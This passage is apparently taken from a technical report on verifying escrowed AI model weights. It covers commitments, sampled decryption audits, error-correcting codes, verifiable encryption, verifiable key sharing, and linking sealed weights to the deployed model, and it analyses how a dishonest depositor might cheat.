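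This works only if the conversion gives the same bytes every time. Picking the largest weight in a block of 32 to set the block's scale is easy to repeat, because the order of comparison doesn't matter. Methods that add up many measurements are riskier, because computers round after each addition and the order can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0. Chips that add in different orders can produce slightly different scales, and a single changed bit gives a different root. The depositor would have to fix the order of operations, the rounding rule and the source of any random numbers.

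Someone also has to run the conversion on the secret weights, which requires a trusted machine or a very elaborate proof. The simplest approach is to deposit the exact files the developer serves and convert them only for chips they don't suit.

### Signed manifests

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a model signing standard in June 2025 that covers part of this task. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file with its hash and carries a digital signature over the whole list. The manifest treats the weights, configuration files and tokenizer as one unit, so replacing any of them makes verification fail. Unlike a root hash alone, the signature also ties the list to a named signer, who cannot easily disown it later.

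The reference software can record each signing in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions, which would provide independent evidence of when a depositor committed itself. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software's documentation, still labels the software "Alpha" and states that it hashes only whole files and parts of files, not individual tables. Splitting the same weights into different files therefore produces a different manifest.

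Adoption of model signing is growing, mostly among companies that distribute models for others to download. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) reports that IBM and Cohere have adopted the method. In a July 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, said version 1.2 would come out soon. Version 2 is meant to hold many signed claims in one file, such as a claim that model B is a quantized copy of model A. That would suit a declared conversion well, though the signature would not prove that the claim is true.

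The format assumes the recipient has the files and can hash them, but an escrow beneficiary does not have the files. A public manifest would also give outsiders the file names and unsalted hashes to test guesses against. The depositor could instead put the manifest inside the deposit, under the salted root, and sign the root. Inspectors should also test the software before they rely on it. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.1.0 had a bug that caused an error when a program used the default signing settings, and version 1.1.1 fixed it.

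### Algebraic commitments

An algebraic alternative to Merkle trees gives shorter proofs. The best-known version is KZG, named after the cryptographers Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. It represents the data as a polynomial. For example, the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*² + 1 represents the data 2, 5 and 10, because those are its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3.

To prove that the second number is 5, the depositor subtracts 5 from the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*² + 1 and divides the result by (*x* − 2). Since *x*² − 4 = (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2), the quotient is *x* + 2 with no remainder. If the depositor falsely claimed the number was 6, the subtraction would give *x*² − 5, which is not divisible by (*x* − 2). The inspector never sees the polynomial. The commitment is the value of *p* at a secret number *s*, and the proof is the value of the quotient at *s*, each disguised as a point on an elliptic curve. An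 operation called a pairing lets the inspector confirm that *p*(*s*) − 5 = (*s* − 2)(*s* + 2) without learning *s*, *p*(*s*) or the value of the quotient.

The commitment and the proof are 48 bytes each on a commonly used curve, however large the data is. *TensorCommitments* (2026) uses algebraic commitments to check the internal values of a model as it runs.

KZG requires stronger assumptions than a hash does. Anyone who knows *s* can forge a proof of any value, so the people who create *s* must destroy it. Many parties can generate *s* jointly, and it stays secret as long as at least one of them deletes its share. Beneficiary states could take part, but a state that joined the agreement later would have to trust the earlier participants. KZG's security also depends on elliptic-curve problems that a large quantum computer could solve, whereas the known quantum attacks on hash functions are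 much weaker.

KZG's shorter proof is hardly worth using to inspect a deposit, because it saves only about 600 bytes for each 1 MiB piece inspected. In a test on a model with seven billion weights, Anchuri and colleagues found that Merkle hashes made up only about 0.1 MB of the 1.7 MB needed to open values from one run. Committing to every byte of a 1 TiB deposit with KZG would also mean dividing it into about 35 billion numbers of 31 bytes each. Each number needs 48 bytes of public setup data, so the setup file would be 1.7 terabytes, larger than the deposit.

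Algebraic commitments are more attractive if the depositor later wants to prove something about the weights in zero knowledge, because such proofs need far less computation for arithmetic than for SHA-256. As an intermediate option, Song builds hash trees over an error-correcting encoding of the weights, so that later proofs can use the weights without revealing them. A depositor could publish both a Merkle root for inspection and an algebraic commitment for proofs, but it would have to show that both cover the same weights.

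### What a root leaves open

Any data has a valid root, including a terabyte of noise or a sabotaged model. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's models. If an insider alters weights before the depositor hashes them, the root fixes the altered version.

A root also does not show that the developer's customers are using the committed model. Anchuri and colleagues assume that someone computed the commitment correctly at the end of training. In an escrow, the depositor computes it, so the assumption covers much of what the beneficiary wants to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment and ensuring that the code and weights are the same during evaluation as in deployment. A published root could be the reference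 for that comparison, but somebody has to measure the weights on the machines that serve customers.

A plaintext root also does not show that the ciphertext contains the weights. But it limits how a depositor can cheat if the depositor publishes both the plaintext and ciphertext roots before anyone chooses which pieces to open. If the inspectors named their pieces first, the depositor could put real weights in those and noise everywhere else.

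## How many pieces must be decrypted to catch a bad deposit?

Inspectors can check whether most of a deposit is genuine by decrypting a tiny, random part of it, as long as they choose that part after the depositor has committed to the whole. If 1% of a 1 TiB deposit is bad, decrypting 459 of its 1,048,576 pieces has a 99% chance of exposing the fault. But a sample that small will almost certainly miss a single bad piece, which is enough to ruin some models. Error-correcting codes can solve this problem by adding about 2% more data.

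### The audit step by step

1. The depositor encrypts each piece under its own key, publishes the plaintext and ciphertext roots, and hands the ciphertext to the custodians.
2. The depositor and the inspectors jointly draw a random number, which determines the pieces to open.
3. The depositor releases the keys and salts for those pieces only.
4. The inspectors decrypt each piece and check it against both roots.
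5. They compare each decrypted piece with the same piece of a trusted reference, such as a copy taken from the machines that serve customers.

A single mismatch fails the deposit. If the encrypted piece matches the ciphertext root but decrypts to the wrong data, a failing disk cannot be the cause, so the depositor either made a mistake or cheated.

For the draw in step 2, each party picks a secret random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers, and a program hashes them together to select the pieces. One honest party is enough to make the result unpredictable. The last party to reveal can still compute the sample beforehand and withhold its number if it dislikes the result, so the agreement should treat a refusal by the depositor as a failed audit.

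The sample can also be chosen without a joint draw. *Fair Data Exchange at Near-Plaintext Efficiency* (Khabbazian, 2025) describes a protocol for selling large files that derives the sample from a hash of the ciphertext and other published values. If an escrow used this method, a depositor could not choose the sample directly, but could change one salt or key, recompute the roots, and repeat until the sample missed every bad piece. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, this would take about a hundred attempts on average. The sample would therefore have to be large enough to make the chance of escape negligible even after trillions of attempts, whereas a joint draw gives the depositor only one attempt.

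### A separate key for every piece

A simple way to derive the piece keys is to hash the master key joined to each piece's number, so that the key to piece *i* is H(master ‖ *i*). Khabbazian's protocol hides each symbol of a file similarly, by adding to it a hash of the secret key and the symbol's position.

Anyone with the master key can compute every piece key almost instantly. Someone who has only the key to piece 3 cannot recover the master key from it, and so cannot compute the key to piece 4. A rule that just added the piece number to the master key would not give this protection, because anyone with one piece key could subtract the number, recover the master key and open the whole deposit.

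The keys to 459 pieces take up less than 15 kilobytes. The best time to release them is at sealing, when the depositor still wants the deposit to pass. If the depositor stopped cooperating later, the custodians would normally have to reassemble the master key to derive even one piece key, and whoever reassembled it could decrypt the whole deposit.

### The chance of missing a fault

If a fraction *f* of the pieces is bad, a randomly chosen piece is good with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* random pieces are all good, and inspectors miss the fault, is about (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The exact chance is slightly lower because inspectors never draw the same piece twice.

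To reduce the chance of missing a bad deposit to *p*, inspectors must decrypt *k* = ln *p* / ln(1 − *f*) pieces. For *f* = 1% and *p* = 1%, this is 4.605 / 0.01005, or 458.2, which rounds up to 459. The table gives the sample size for two confidence levels, with the amount of decrypted data in brackets.

| Share of pieces that are bad | 99% chance of detection | Chance of escape of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) |
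|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 (44 MiB) | 264 (264 MiB) |
| 1% | 459 (459 MiB) | 2,759 (2.7 GiB) |
| 0.1% | 4,603 (4.5 GiB) | 27,712 (27 GiB) |

The formula does not include the size of the deposit. Cloud-storage researchers use the same calculation to check that a company still holds a customer's file. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues show that if 1% of a file's 10,000 blocks are corrupt, checking 460 random blocks gives a better than 99% chance of detection. That sample is 4.6% of the file. A million-piece deposit with the same share of bad pieces would need a sample of about the same number, or about 0.05% of the deposit.

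Smaller pieces would therefore expose less. If the depositor cut the same file into 64 KiB pieces, 459 of them would total only 29 MiB, and each would need four more hashes to check. But each piece would also be less likely to contain a scattered error. If a depositor put one wrong number in each mebibyte of the file, it would spoil every 1 MiB piece but only one in sixteen of the smaller ones.

### Why the pieces need a reference

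A decrypted piece is a long list of numbers. Trained weights have a recognisable spread of values, so an inspector could probably rule out random digits. But last year's model, a free open-weight model, or the right model with its tables shuffled would have a similar spread. A depositor could seal any of these, compute the plaintext root from the same file, and pass steps 1 to 4 without cheating on any of them.

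Only the comparison in step 5 would catch this. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, note that a storage customer who has kept a copy can compare random blocks with it. A beneficiary has no copy, so the reference has to come from a source both sides trust. The reference can be the plaintext root of the genuine model, measured by a trusted machine. Each piece is then checked against that root, and inspectors don't need a full set of readable weights. The reference must use the same canonical form as the deposit, or every piece will fail.

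### When one bad number is enough

The chance that 459 random pieces include one particular piece is 459 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 2,300. If only one piece is bad, inspectors would have to open 99% of the deposit to have a 99% chance of finding it.

This matters because a model can tolerate a little damage in most places, but not always everywhere. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some models depend on six or fewer individual weights, called super weights. Setting one of these to zero in Llama-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, cut its average score on seven tests from 70% to 35% and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 5.67 to 1,211. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% confidence, while the damaged model favoured "the" at 9%. Removing the 7,000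 largest other weights instead lowered the average score by less than one point.

A super weight sits in an early layer and turns an already large signal into an enormous one, which then passes unchanged through the rest of the model. Restoring only that signal recovered about 42% of the lost quality. A saboteur could find these weights easily, since Yu and colleagues' method only requires running the model on one prompt. At 16 bits per weight, Llama-7B takes up about 13,000 pieces of 1 MiB, so an audit of 459 pieces would have less than a 4% chance of opening the one with the super weight.

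Not every model is known to be this fragile. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. Deleting one weight cut Mistral-7B's score on a four-choice science test from 80.3% to 25.6%, which is no better than guessing. In five other models, deleting two weights made no measurable difference, but the researchers picked those weights by size alone, and the critical weights are not always the largest.

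Most of today's largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are mixtures of experts, which have a similar weakness. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its average score on five hard tests of science, mathematics and programming fell from 75.6 to 1.8, while removing random experts had almost no effect. If those ten experts occupy about 0.06% of the file, 459 samples would have roughly a one in four chance of hitting them. The chance would be lower if a saboteur didn't need to damage all ten, which might be the case.

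Such damage is sometimes repairable. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes deleting a super weight from the small model OLMo-1B and training a tiny patch that recovered about 93% of the lost performance. But whoever trained the patch knew exactly what was missing. A beneficiary with a broken model and no reference outputs would first have to discover that its copy had been sabotaged.

### Letting the beneficiary repair small damage

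*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) introduced a way for customers to test random blocks of a stored file without downloading it. These spot checks expose damage to a large part of the file but miss very small losses. Juels and Kaliski's "proofs of retrievability" add error-correcting data so that the customer can repair those small losses.

The usual method is a Reed–Solomon code. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 5. The code treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, then extends the line to positions 3 and 4, where its heights are 7 and 9. The depositor stores all four numbers. If someone changes the 5 to a 6, the other three points still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. Anyone reading the data can therefore find the wrong number and correct it.

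Correcting one error at an unknown position generally takes two extra symbols, so correcting errors in 1% of the file takes about 2% more data. If the reader already knows which symbols are bad, one extra symbol is enough for each. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) uses this to save space by treating any block that fails an integrity check as missing. A beneficiary could do the same if a trusted machine had measured the plaintext root of the genuine model. If the depositor computed the root instead, the hashes might match the damaged pieces, and the beneficiary would need the full 2%.

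For a 1 TiB deposit, 2% is about 21,400 check pieces, which the depositor adds before encryption. The correct file contains the genuine weights and their check pieces. If the sealed file differs from the correct one in more than 1% of the pieces, a sample of 459 pieces has at least a 99% chance of revealing the fault. If it differs in 1% or less, the beneficiary can restore the genuine weights after opening the file.

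If a saboteur alters one super weight but leaves the check pieces alone, the decoder undoes the change. If the saboteur recomputes the check pieces to match the altered weight, all 21,400 of them change, and a sample of 459 pieces would miss the sabotage only about once in 10,000 audits.

### One code for the whole deposit

This argument requires a single code that covers the whole deposit, which most storage systems avoid because it is slow. Juels and Kaliski instead divide the file into groups, each with 223 blocks of data and 32 of redundancy. In their example, a 2-gigabyte file grows by about 14%. If the storage company corrupts 0.5% of the blocks, the chance that the customer cannot recover the file is below 1 in 200,000.

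Juels and Kaliski's scheme is secure only if the storage company does not know which blocks belong together. A company that knew could destroy 17 blocks in one group, one more than the code can repair, and spot checks would almost never detect it. They therefore encrypt the file and shuffle it in a secret order. In an escrow, shuffling is no defence because the depositor does the encoding and knows every group. The depositor could alter one weight and recompute only the 32 check pieces in that weight's group. An audit of 459 pieces would catch this about 1% of the time.

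In 2008, Curtmola and colleagues considered codes over a whole file impractical. With a fast algorithm, encoding a terabyte this way requires several trillion arithmetic steps, which should take hours on a modern server. Repair is slower, but the beneficiary would need to do it only once, and only if something was wrong.

### Checking the encoding

The depositor could also fill all 21,400 check pieces with noise, include the noise in its plaintext root, and zero one super weight. Inspectors with a reference for the weights but not for the check pieces would see nothing wrong unless they happened to open the piece containing that weight. The beneficiary would then be unable to repair the piece, because the check pieces would contain no valid redundancy.

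Blockchain designers know this trick. In some blockchains, the computer that produces a new block of transactions encodes it, and small devices sample the encoded block to check that the data are available. *Coded Merkle Tree* (2019) describes how a malicious producer can miscode the block so that nobody can decode it. In *LazyLedger* (2019), computers that hold the full block look for miscoding and warn the small devices, which can confirm the error by recomputing the code and comparing the result with the Merkle root.

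According to *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018), proving that data was encoded incorrectly with an ordinary code requires all the original data. The paper instead arranges the data in a square and encodes every row and column, so one bad row or column is enough to prove the fault. For a million pieces, the proof then needs only about a thousand. But this method still depends on independent parties who can read all the data, and an escrow has none.

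The machine that holds the reference could instead encode the genuine weights, build the hash tree over weights and check pieces together, and release only the root. Algebraic commitments avoid the re-encoding. Khabbazian shows that a KZG commitment to a file also fixes every value of its Reed–Solomon extension, so inspectors can test a check piece directly against the commitment. *Information Dispersal with Provable Retrievability for Rollups* (2021) likewise uses a commitment that a producer can open only to pieces of a valid encoding. KZG needs a very large setup file for a terabyte of weights, so the reference machine may be the easier choice.

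### Sealing many copies and opening most of them

Cut-and-choose applies the same principle to whole copies. The depositor seals *m* copies of the model, each with its own master key. The inspectors choose one at random to keep, and the depositor opens all the others for full examination. A single bad copy escapes detection only if the inspectors keep it, and the chance of that is 1/*m*. This chance is 10% with ten copies, and 99% confidence requires a hundred copies.

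A full examination can find one wrong number in a trillion. It also tests parts of the arrangement that sampling leaves out, such as the custodians' key shares. For each opened copy, the custodians can combine their shares and confirm that the resulting master key decrypts everything. In an ordinary sampled audit, a depositor who gave the custodians useless shares might still pass by releasing good piece keys.

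A bad deposit is much less likely to succeed if the beneficiary keeps several copies and needs only one to work. Suppose the depositor seals twenty copies and the inspectors open ten. To avoid detection and still leave the beneficiary without a good copy, the depositor would have to spoil exactly the ten that stay sealed. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten copies from twenty, so the depositor's chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 184,756. The ten remaining copies need only about ten terabytes of storage.

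In cut-and-choose, every copy contains the same secret weights, so opening even one reveals the whole model. The method is therefore suitable only in a place that no data can leave, and the inspectors and the depositor must destroy the storage together afterwards. Sampling is much easier for a developer to accept.

### What repeated audits give away

One audit of 459 pieces exposes far too little to run the model, though it reveals the number format and might show whether the developer reused parts of someone else's model. But monthly audits with fresh samples of that size would expose about 5% of the weights over ten years, or about 27% if each sample had 2,759 pieces. Inspectors from different states could also pool what they had seen.

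Most repeat audits are unnecessary because, once a deposit has passed, the ciphertext root is enough to detect later changes. Storage proofs allow similar checks remotely. Juels and Kaliski hide random blocks called sentinels in the encrypted file and later ask the storage company for some of them. Because the sentinels reveal nothing about the file, they would not expose a depositor that had encrypted noise instead of model weights. Several beneficiaries can also share one audit if each contributes a number to the draw that selects which pieces to decrypt.

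A new audit is necessary when the depositor re-encrypts the deposit or replaces the model. The inspectors need a fresh sample, because the depositor knows which pieces they opened last time and could make only those genuine. Leakage can add up across audits even if the depositor replaces the model. If the new version is a lightly retrained copy of the old one, most weights may have barely changed, so the pieces opened in both audits together reveal more of the same model.

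The parties could agree on a lifetime limit on decryption, such as 1% of the pieces for each family of related models. That would allow 22 audits of 459 pieces each, but only three of 2,759. Inspectors could check more pieces by making the comparisons on an isolated machine that reports only whether each piece passed, but they would then have to trust the machine.

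## Can it be proved, without the key, that the ciphertext holds the right weights?

Sampled decryption reveals some of the weights and does not test the custodians' key shares. Ideally, the depositor would prove that the ciphertext holds the committed weights and that the shares can decrypt it, without revealing the weights or the shares. Cryptographers have worked on both kinds of proof since the early 1990s, when the US government wanted a way to decrypt its citizens' calls.

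### The Clipper chip and Micali's alternative

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, an encryption chip that would protect calls and data but let police with legal authority decrypt them. Each conversation began with a 128-bit escrow field containing the conversation's key, encrypted under a second key unique to the sender's chip. Two federal agencies each held half of the second key. The receiving chip did not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.

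But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unique key, so it could not check whether the field held the right conversation key. It could only test a 16-bit checksum, which about one in 65,536 random strings would pass. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes feeding random fields to a prototype card until one passed. Each attempt took 38 milliseconds, so a forgery took about 42 minutes on average, and 60 cards working together would take under 45 seconds on average. The other party's chip would accept the forged field and the conversation would work normally, but the police would recover only random bits.

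NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology still met its basic objective. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), Blaze called the search "a very low barrier even in 1993". As he suggested at the time, a checksum of 32 or 64 bits would have made guessing impractical. A longer checksum would not help with an escrowed model, because the depositor creates the whole file and can calculate a correct checksum for anything, including noise.

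*Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Micali, 1993), a paper from a 1992 conference, had already described a better approach, which divides a user's private key among five trustees and lets each one check its share. Suppose the private key is 7 and there are only two trustees, with shares of 3 and 4. The user publishes 8 (2³), 16 (2⁴) and the public key, 128 (2⁷). The first trustee confirms that 2 to the power of its share is 8, and the second does the same for 16. A registry then confirms that 8 × 16 = 128. Since multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, the two shares must add up to the private key, although neither trustee has seen the other's share and the registry has seen neither.

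With ordinary numbers, anyone could work back from 128 to 7. Real systems do the same calculations with remainders after division by a huge prime, or with points on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse these calculations on today's computers, although a large quantum computer could. The US government acquired a licence to Micali's technology, according to Kilian and Leighton (1994).

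### What verifiable encryption proves

Micali's trustees check a key. Verifiable encryption extends the idea to the encrypted data by attaching a proof of what the ciphertext contains. For a deposit, the depositor would publish four things:

- a commitment to the weights;
- the ciphertext;
- a value that fixes the key without revealing it, like the 128 above;
- a proof that connects the other three.

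If the proof passes, anyone who later obtains the key can recover the committed weights from the ciphertext. The proof should be zero-knowledge, so checking it reveals nothing about the weights or the key. Every beneficiary could then run the check on its own computers, without an inspector or any decrypted pieces of the weights.

General methods for proving such statements existed when Micali wrote. They involved turning the statement into a very large graph and proving in zero knowledge that it can be coloured with three colours. Micali judged the amount of computation formidable even for a single key, so a terabyte of weights needs a method designed for large files.

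### Fair Data Exchange

Tas, Seres and colleagues (2024) designed such a method, Fair Data Exchange, for selling files between strangers. A buyer does not want to pay for a file it cannot inspect, and a seller does not want to send a readable file before being paid. *New paper alert* from a16z crypto (2024) summarises the protocol's three steps. The buyer names the KZG commitment that the file should match. The seller sends the encrypted file with a proof that it matches. The buyer checks the proof, and a blockchain then swaps the payment for the key.

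An escrow needs only the middle step. The depositor takes the seller's place, custodians hold the key until the agreed event, and no blockchain is needed. The seller can reuse its work for several buyers of the same file, so a depositor could prepare one proof for all the beneficiaries.

One version of the protocol uses a form of ElGamal encryption. Suppose again that the key is 7, and that the first number in the file is 5. The depositor publishes 2⁷ = 128 to fix the key and encrypts the number as 3⁷ × 10⁵ = 218,700,000. Someone with the key divides this by 3⁷, gets 100,000, and tries powers of ten until one matches. For the next number, the depositor replaces 3 with a different base so that equal numbers don't produce the same ciphertext.

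With this cipher, multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them, just as 10⁵ × 10² = 10⁷. A verifier can therefore compare a random weighted sum of all the encrypted numbers with the KZG commitment without decrypting any of them. A file that differed from the committed one would almost certainly give the wrong sum.

The drawback is that decryption ends with a search. To keep the search short, the depositor has to split the weights into numbers a few bytes long and prove that each one is small enough to find. On a common curve, a four-byte number becomes a 48-byte point, 12 times as large.

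Khabbazian, whose 2025 protocol improves on this one, reports that producing the proof for a 32 MiB file took about 6,295 seconds (1.75 hours) and that the ciphertext was at least ten times the size of the data. At that speed, one machine would need about six years for a terabyte. The work divides easily, so a thousand machines could finish in a few days, but custodians would still have to store at least 10 terabytes.

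### Proving only a sample

Khabbazian's first improvement is to prove the encryption of only a random sample of the file. As in a sampled audit, the depositor first adds error-correcting redundancy, so the beneficiary can repair any damage too small for the sample to reveal. This reduced the time to produce a proof for 32 MiB from 6,295 seconds to 4.8 seconds. Checking the proof took about one second on an ordinary desktop computer, regardless of file size. But the depositor still had to encrypt the whole file with ElGamal, so the ciphertext was as large as before.

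A second version uses ElGamal only for the sample:

1. The depositor extends the file with redundant numbers, which the KZG commitment to the original file also fixes.
2. It picks a key *s* and publishes a value that fixes it, as 128 fixes 7.
3. It hides each number *xᵢ* by adding a mask, the hash H(*s*, *i*), which a computer can produce quickly.
4. A hash of the commitment, the published key value and the entire ciphertext selects the sample.
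5. For the sampled positions only, the depositor encrypts each number a second time with ElGamal and proves that these ciphertexts match the commitment.
6. A short zero-knowledge proof shows that both ciphertexts at each sampled position contain the same number, and that both use the key fixed in step 2.

Without step 6, a depositor could put noise in the masked file and real weights in the small ElGamal sample. The final proof adds less than a tenth of a second to the checking time, and the ciphertext is less than 50% larger than the file. Someone who later gets the key only has to recompute the masks and subtract them, which requires no search.

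More redundancy allows a smaller sample. At a standard security level, Khabbazian's formula requires 256 numbers if the redundancy adds 50% to the file, and 1,280 if it adds 10%. With 10% redundancy, the beneficiary can repair errors in about 4.5% of the extended file without knowing where they are. A depositor that spoiled slightly more than that would have a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁶ of escaping detection in a sample of 1,280. The depositor would be very unlikely to find a favourable sample even by trying trillions of versions of the ciphertext.

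The sampled weights stay secret, unlike in sampled decryption. A larger sample takes the depositor more computing time, but neither enlarging the sample nor repeating the audit reveals anything more about the weights.

Low redundancy makes the zero-knowledge proof slow, because each sampled number requires elliptic-curve calculations inside it. *Efficient Fair Data Exchange without In-Circuit Public-Key Operations* (Kim, Kim and Oh, 2026) removes the second set of ciphertexts and checks the sampled numbers directly against the KZG commitment. For a 2 MiB file with about 10% redundancy, the sender's total computing time fell from 179.6 to 2.75 seconds. The ciphertext was about 1.1 times the size of the data.

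### An estimate for a one-terabyte deposit

The 32 MiB file in Khabbazian's comparison is about 30,000 times smaller than a one-terabyte deposit, so any figure for a full deposit is an estimate. A single KZG commitment to the whole deposit would need an enormous setup file. To avoid this, the depositor could divide the deposit into 1,000 files of one gigabyte, each with its own commitment, redundancy and sample. The files could share one setup file of about 1.5 gigabytes. Since each file would have its own full sample, a depositor could not avoid detection by concentrating the damage in one file.

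| Item | Rough estimate for 1 TB | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 1.1 TB | 10% redundancy |
| Commitments | 3 hours for each pass over the weights | a large server handles 3 million numbers per second |
| Proofs for the samples | 46 minutes | 2.75 seconds per file, as in Kim and colleagues' test |
| Checking | 17 minutes | one second per file |

The third row is the least certain. It is based on the assumption that most of the 2.75 seconds goes to the sampled numbers, whose count stays the same as a file grows. With the slower method that Kim and colleagues used for comparison, the figure in that row would be about 50 hours. The depositor would also have to add the redundancy, compute 35 billion masks and make more than one pass over the weights to produce the proofs. The whole job would probably take between a day and a week on one large server, which would cost little compared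 with training a leading model.

The depositor can do all of this inside its own data centre, and only the ciphertext, commitments and proofs have to leave. The software may be the bigger practical problem, because nobody appears to have run it on anything close to a terabyte, and a bug could let a false proof pass or reveal part of the key. Beneficiaries would want at least two independently written checking programs.

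### Checking the custodians' key shares

A proof about the ciphertext is of little use if the custodians cannot reconstruct the key. Micali points out that in ordinary secret sharing, a dishonest dealer can hand out junk shares, and the holders discover this only when they combine them. Shares can also be consistent with one another but produce a number that isn't the key. Micali's scheme prevents both problems, but its simplest form requires every trustee to take part. An escrow that six of nine parties can open needs a check that works for a threshold.

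Consider the straight-line method, in which any two custodians can recover the key. With a key of 7 and a slope of 3, the line is *P*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, and custodians 1, 2 and 3 receive 10, 13 and 16. The depositor publishes two values, one for the key and one for the slope:

*C*₀ = 2⁷ = 128 and *C*₁ = 2³ = 8.

Custodian *i* checks that 2 to the power of its share equals *C*₀ × *C*₁ⁱ. Custodian 2's share is 13, and 2¹³ and 128 × 8² both equal 8,192. If the depositor had sent 14 instead, the check would have failed, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. The custodian learns neither the key nor anyone else's share.

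A six-of-nine rule uses a curve with six coefficients instead of a line with two, so the depositor publishes six values, *C*₀ to *C*₅. The check equation becomes

*g*^*P*(*i*) = *C*₀ · *C*₁^*i* · *C*₂^(*i*²) · *C*₃^(*i*³) · *C*₄^(*i*⁴) · *C*₅^(*i*⁵),

where *g* is the public base, which was 2 in the example.

So far, only the custodian that holds a share can check it. A beneficiary that holds no share would have to trust the custodians, and a custodian allied with the depositor might lie. Publicly verifiable secret sharing lets anyone check every share. The depositor encrypts each share so that only its custodian can read it, publishes all the encrypted shares, and proves that each one satisfies the equation. In the example, anyone can calculate from *C*₀ and *C*₁ that 2 raised to custodian 2's share must give 8,192. The depositor then proves that the encrypted share contains that exponent.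 This is verifiable encryption again, but of a 32-byte number, so even the slow methods are fast enough.

*C*₀ must also equal the value that fixed the key in the proof about the ciphertext (128 in both examples), which connects the shares to the deposit. If they match, any qualifying group of custodians with valid shares can recover the key that opens the file. The equation also identifies any custodian that submits a false share when the deposit is opened.

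### One ciphertext, two keys

A depositor might prefer a common cipher such as AES-GCM, with sampled decryption in place of a proof. AES-GCM is an authenticated cipher that attaches a short tag to each ciphertext and rejects the ciphertext if the tag is wrong. The tag protects against changes to the file by anyone who doesn't know the key, but someone who knows two keys can still make a ciphertext that passes the tag check under both.

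The weakness comes from how the cipher calculates the tag. It multiplies each block of ciphertext by a power of a secret number, adds up the results and then adds a second secret number. Both secrets come from the key. Take a ciphertext of two blocks, *a* and *b*, and suppose that key A produces the secrets 2 and 20, while key B produces 3 and 3. The tags are then:

- key A: 4*a* + 2*b* + 20
- key B: 9*a* + 3*b* + 3

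They are equal whenever 5*a* + *b* = 17. A cheat can choose *a* = 2, solve for *b* = 7, and get a tag of 42 under both keys. The real cipher uses a different kind of arithmetic, but the cheat still only has to solve one simple equation.

The tag also covers an optional unencrypted header. A depositor could encrypt the real weights under key A, then adjust only one block of the header so that key B gives the same tag. Under key B, the same ciphertext would decrypt to noise without any error message. The depositor could do this for every piece, give the inspectors the A keys for their sample, and divide the master key for the B keys among the custodians. Custodians who combined their shares to test a piece would see a valid tag and would miss the problem unless they also compared the result with the plaintext root.

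Key-committing encryption prevents this by making each ciphertext valid under only one key. A simple way to do this is to store a hash of the key with each piece and have the software reject any key with a different hash. The depositor would then have to find a hash collision to cheat. The hashes add 32 bytes per piece, or 32 MiB for a deposit of about a million pieces. The ciphertext root should cover them so that the depositor cannot replace them later.

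The custodians' master key might still produce none of the committed piece keys. The depositor would have to prove that it produces them, at least for a random sample of pieces. Khabbazian's method includes such a proof in step 6, which shows that the sampled masks come from the key that the custodians' shares must match.

### Whether the committed file is the right model

A buyer in Fair Data Exchange already knows which commitment to ask for. When the file is old blockchain data, for example, the blockchain published the commitment. A beneficiary has no such record of the model it was promised, so a depositor could commit to last year's model and still produce valid proofs. *Towards Probabilistic Semantic Assurance in Decentralized Data Exchange* (Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues) describes the same gap in data markets, where a seller can deliver exactly the data it committed to even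 if that data is outdated, corrupted or unsuitable.

As with sampled decryption, the reference has to come from a trusted measurement of the genuine weights. If a trusted machine in the developer's live service computed the KZG commitments, the proofs would link the weights in service to the custodians' ciphertext without revealing any weights. If the machine produced only a Merkle root, the depositor would also have to prove that the root and the KZG commitments cover the same numbers, so having the machine compute both would be simpler.

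## How can the sealed weights be matched to the model in service?

Sampled decryption and verifiable encryption can both show that a deposit holds a particular set of weights, but each needs a trusted measurement of the genuine model. The service customers already use is the natural place to take that measurement, because a developer that served everyone a poor model would soon lose customers. Protected chips could hash the weights in service, inspectors could replay recorded replies on the sealed copy, or statisticians could compare text from the served model and the sealed copy. All three methods need a precise definition of the model in service.

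### What counts as the deployed model

A customer who asks for one model may get an answer from another. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that safety classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5. By default, the company's apps pass blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. Programmers who connect to the model directly must turn this feature on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response then names the model that answered. For about an hour after a conversation switches, its later requests can go straight to the replacement.

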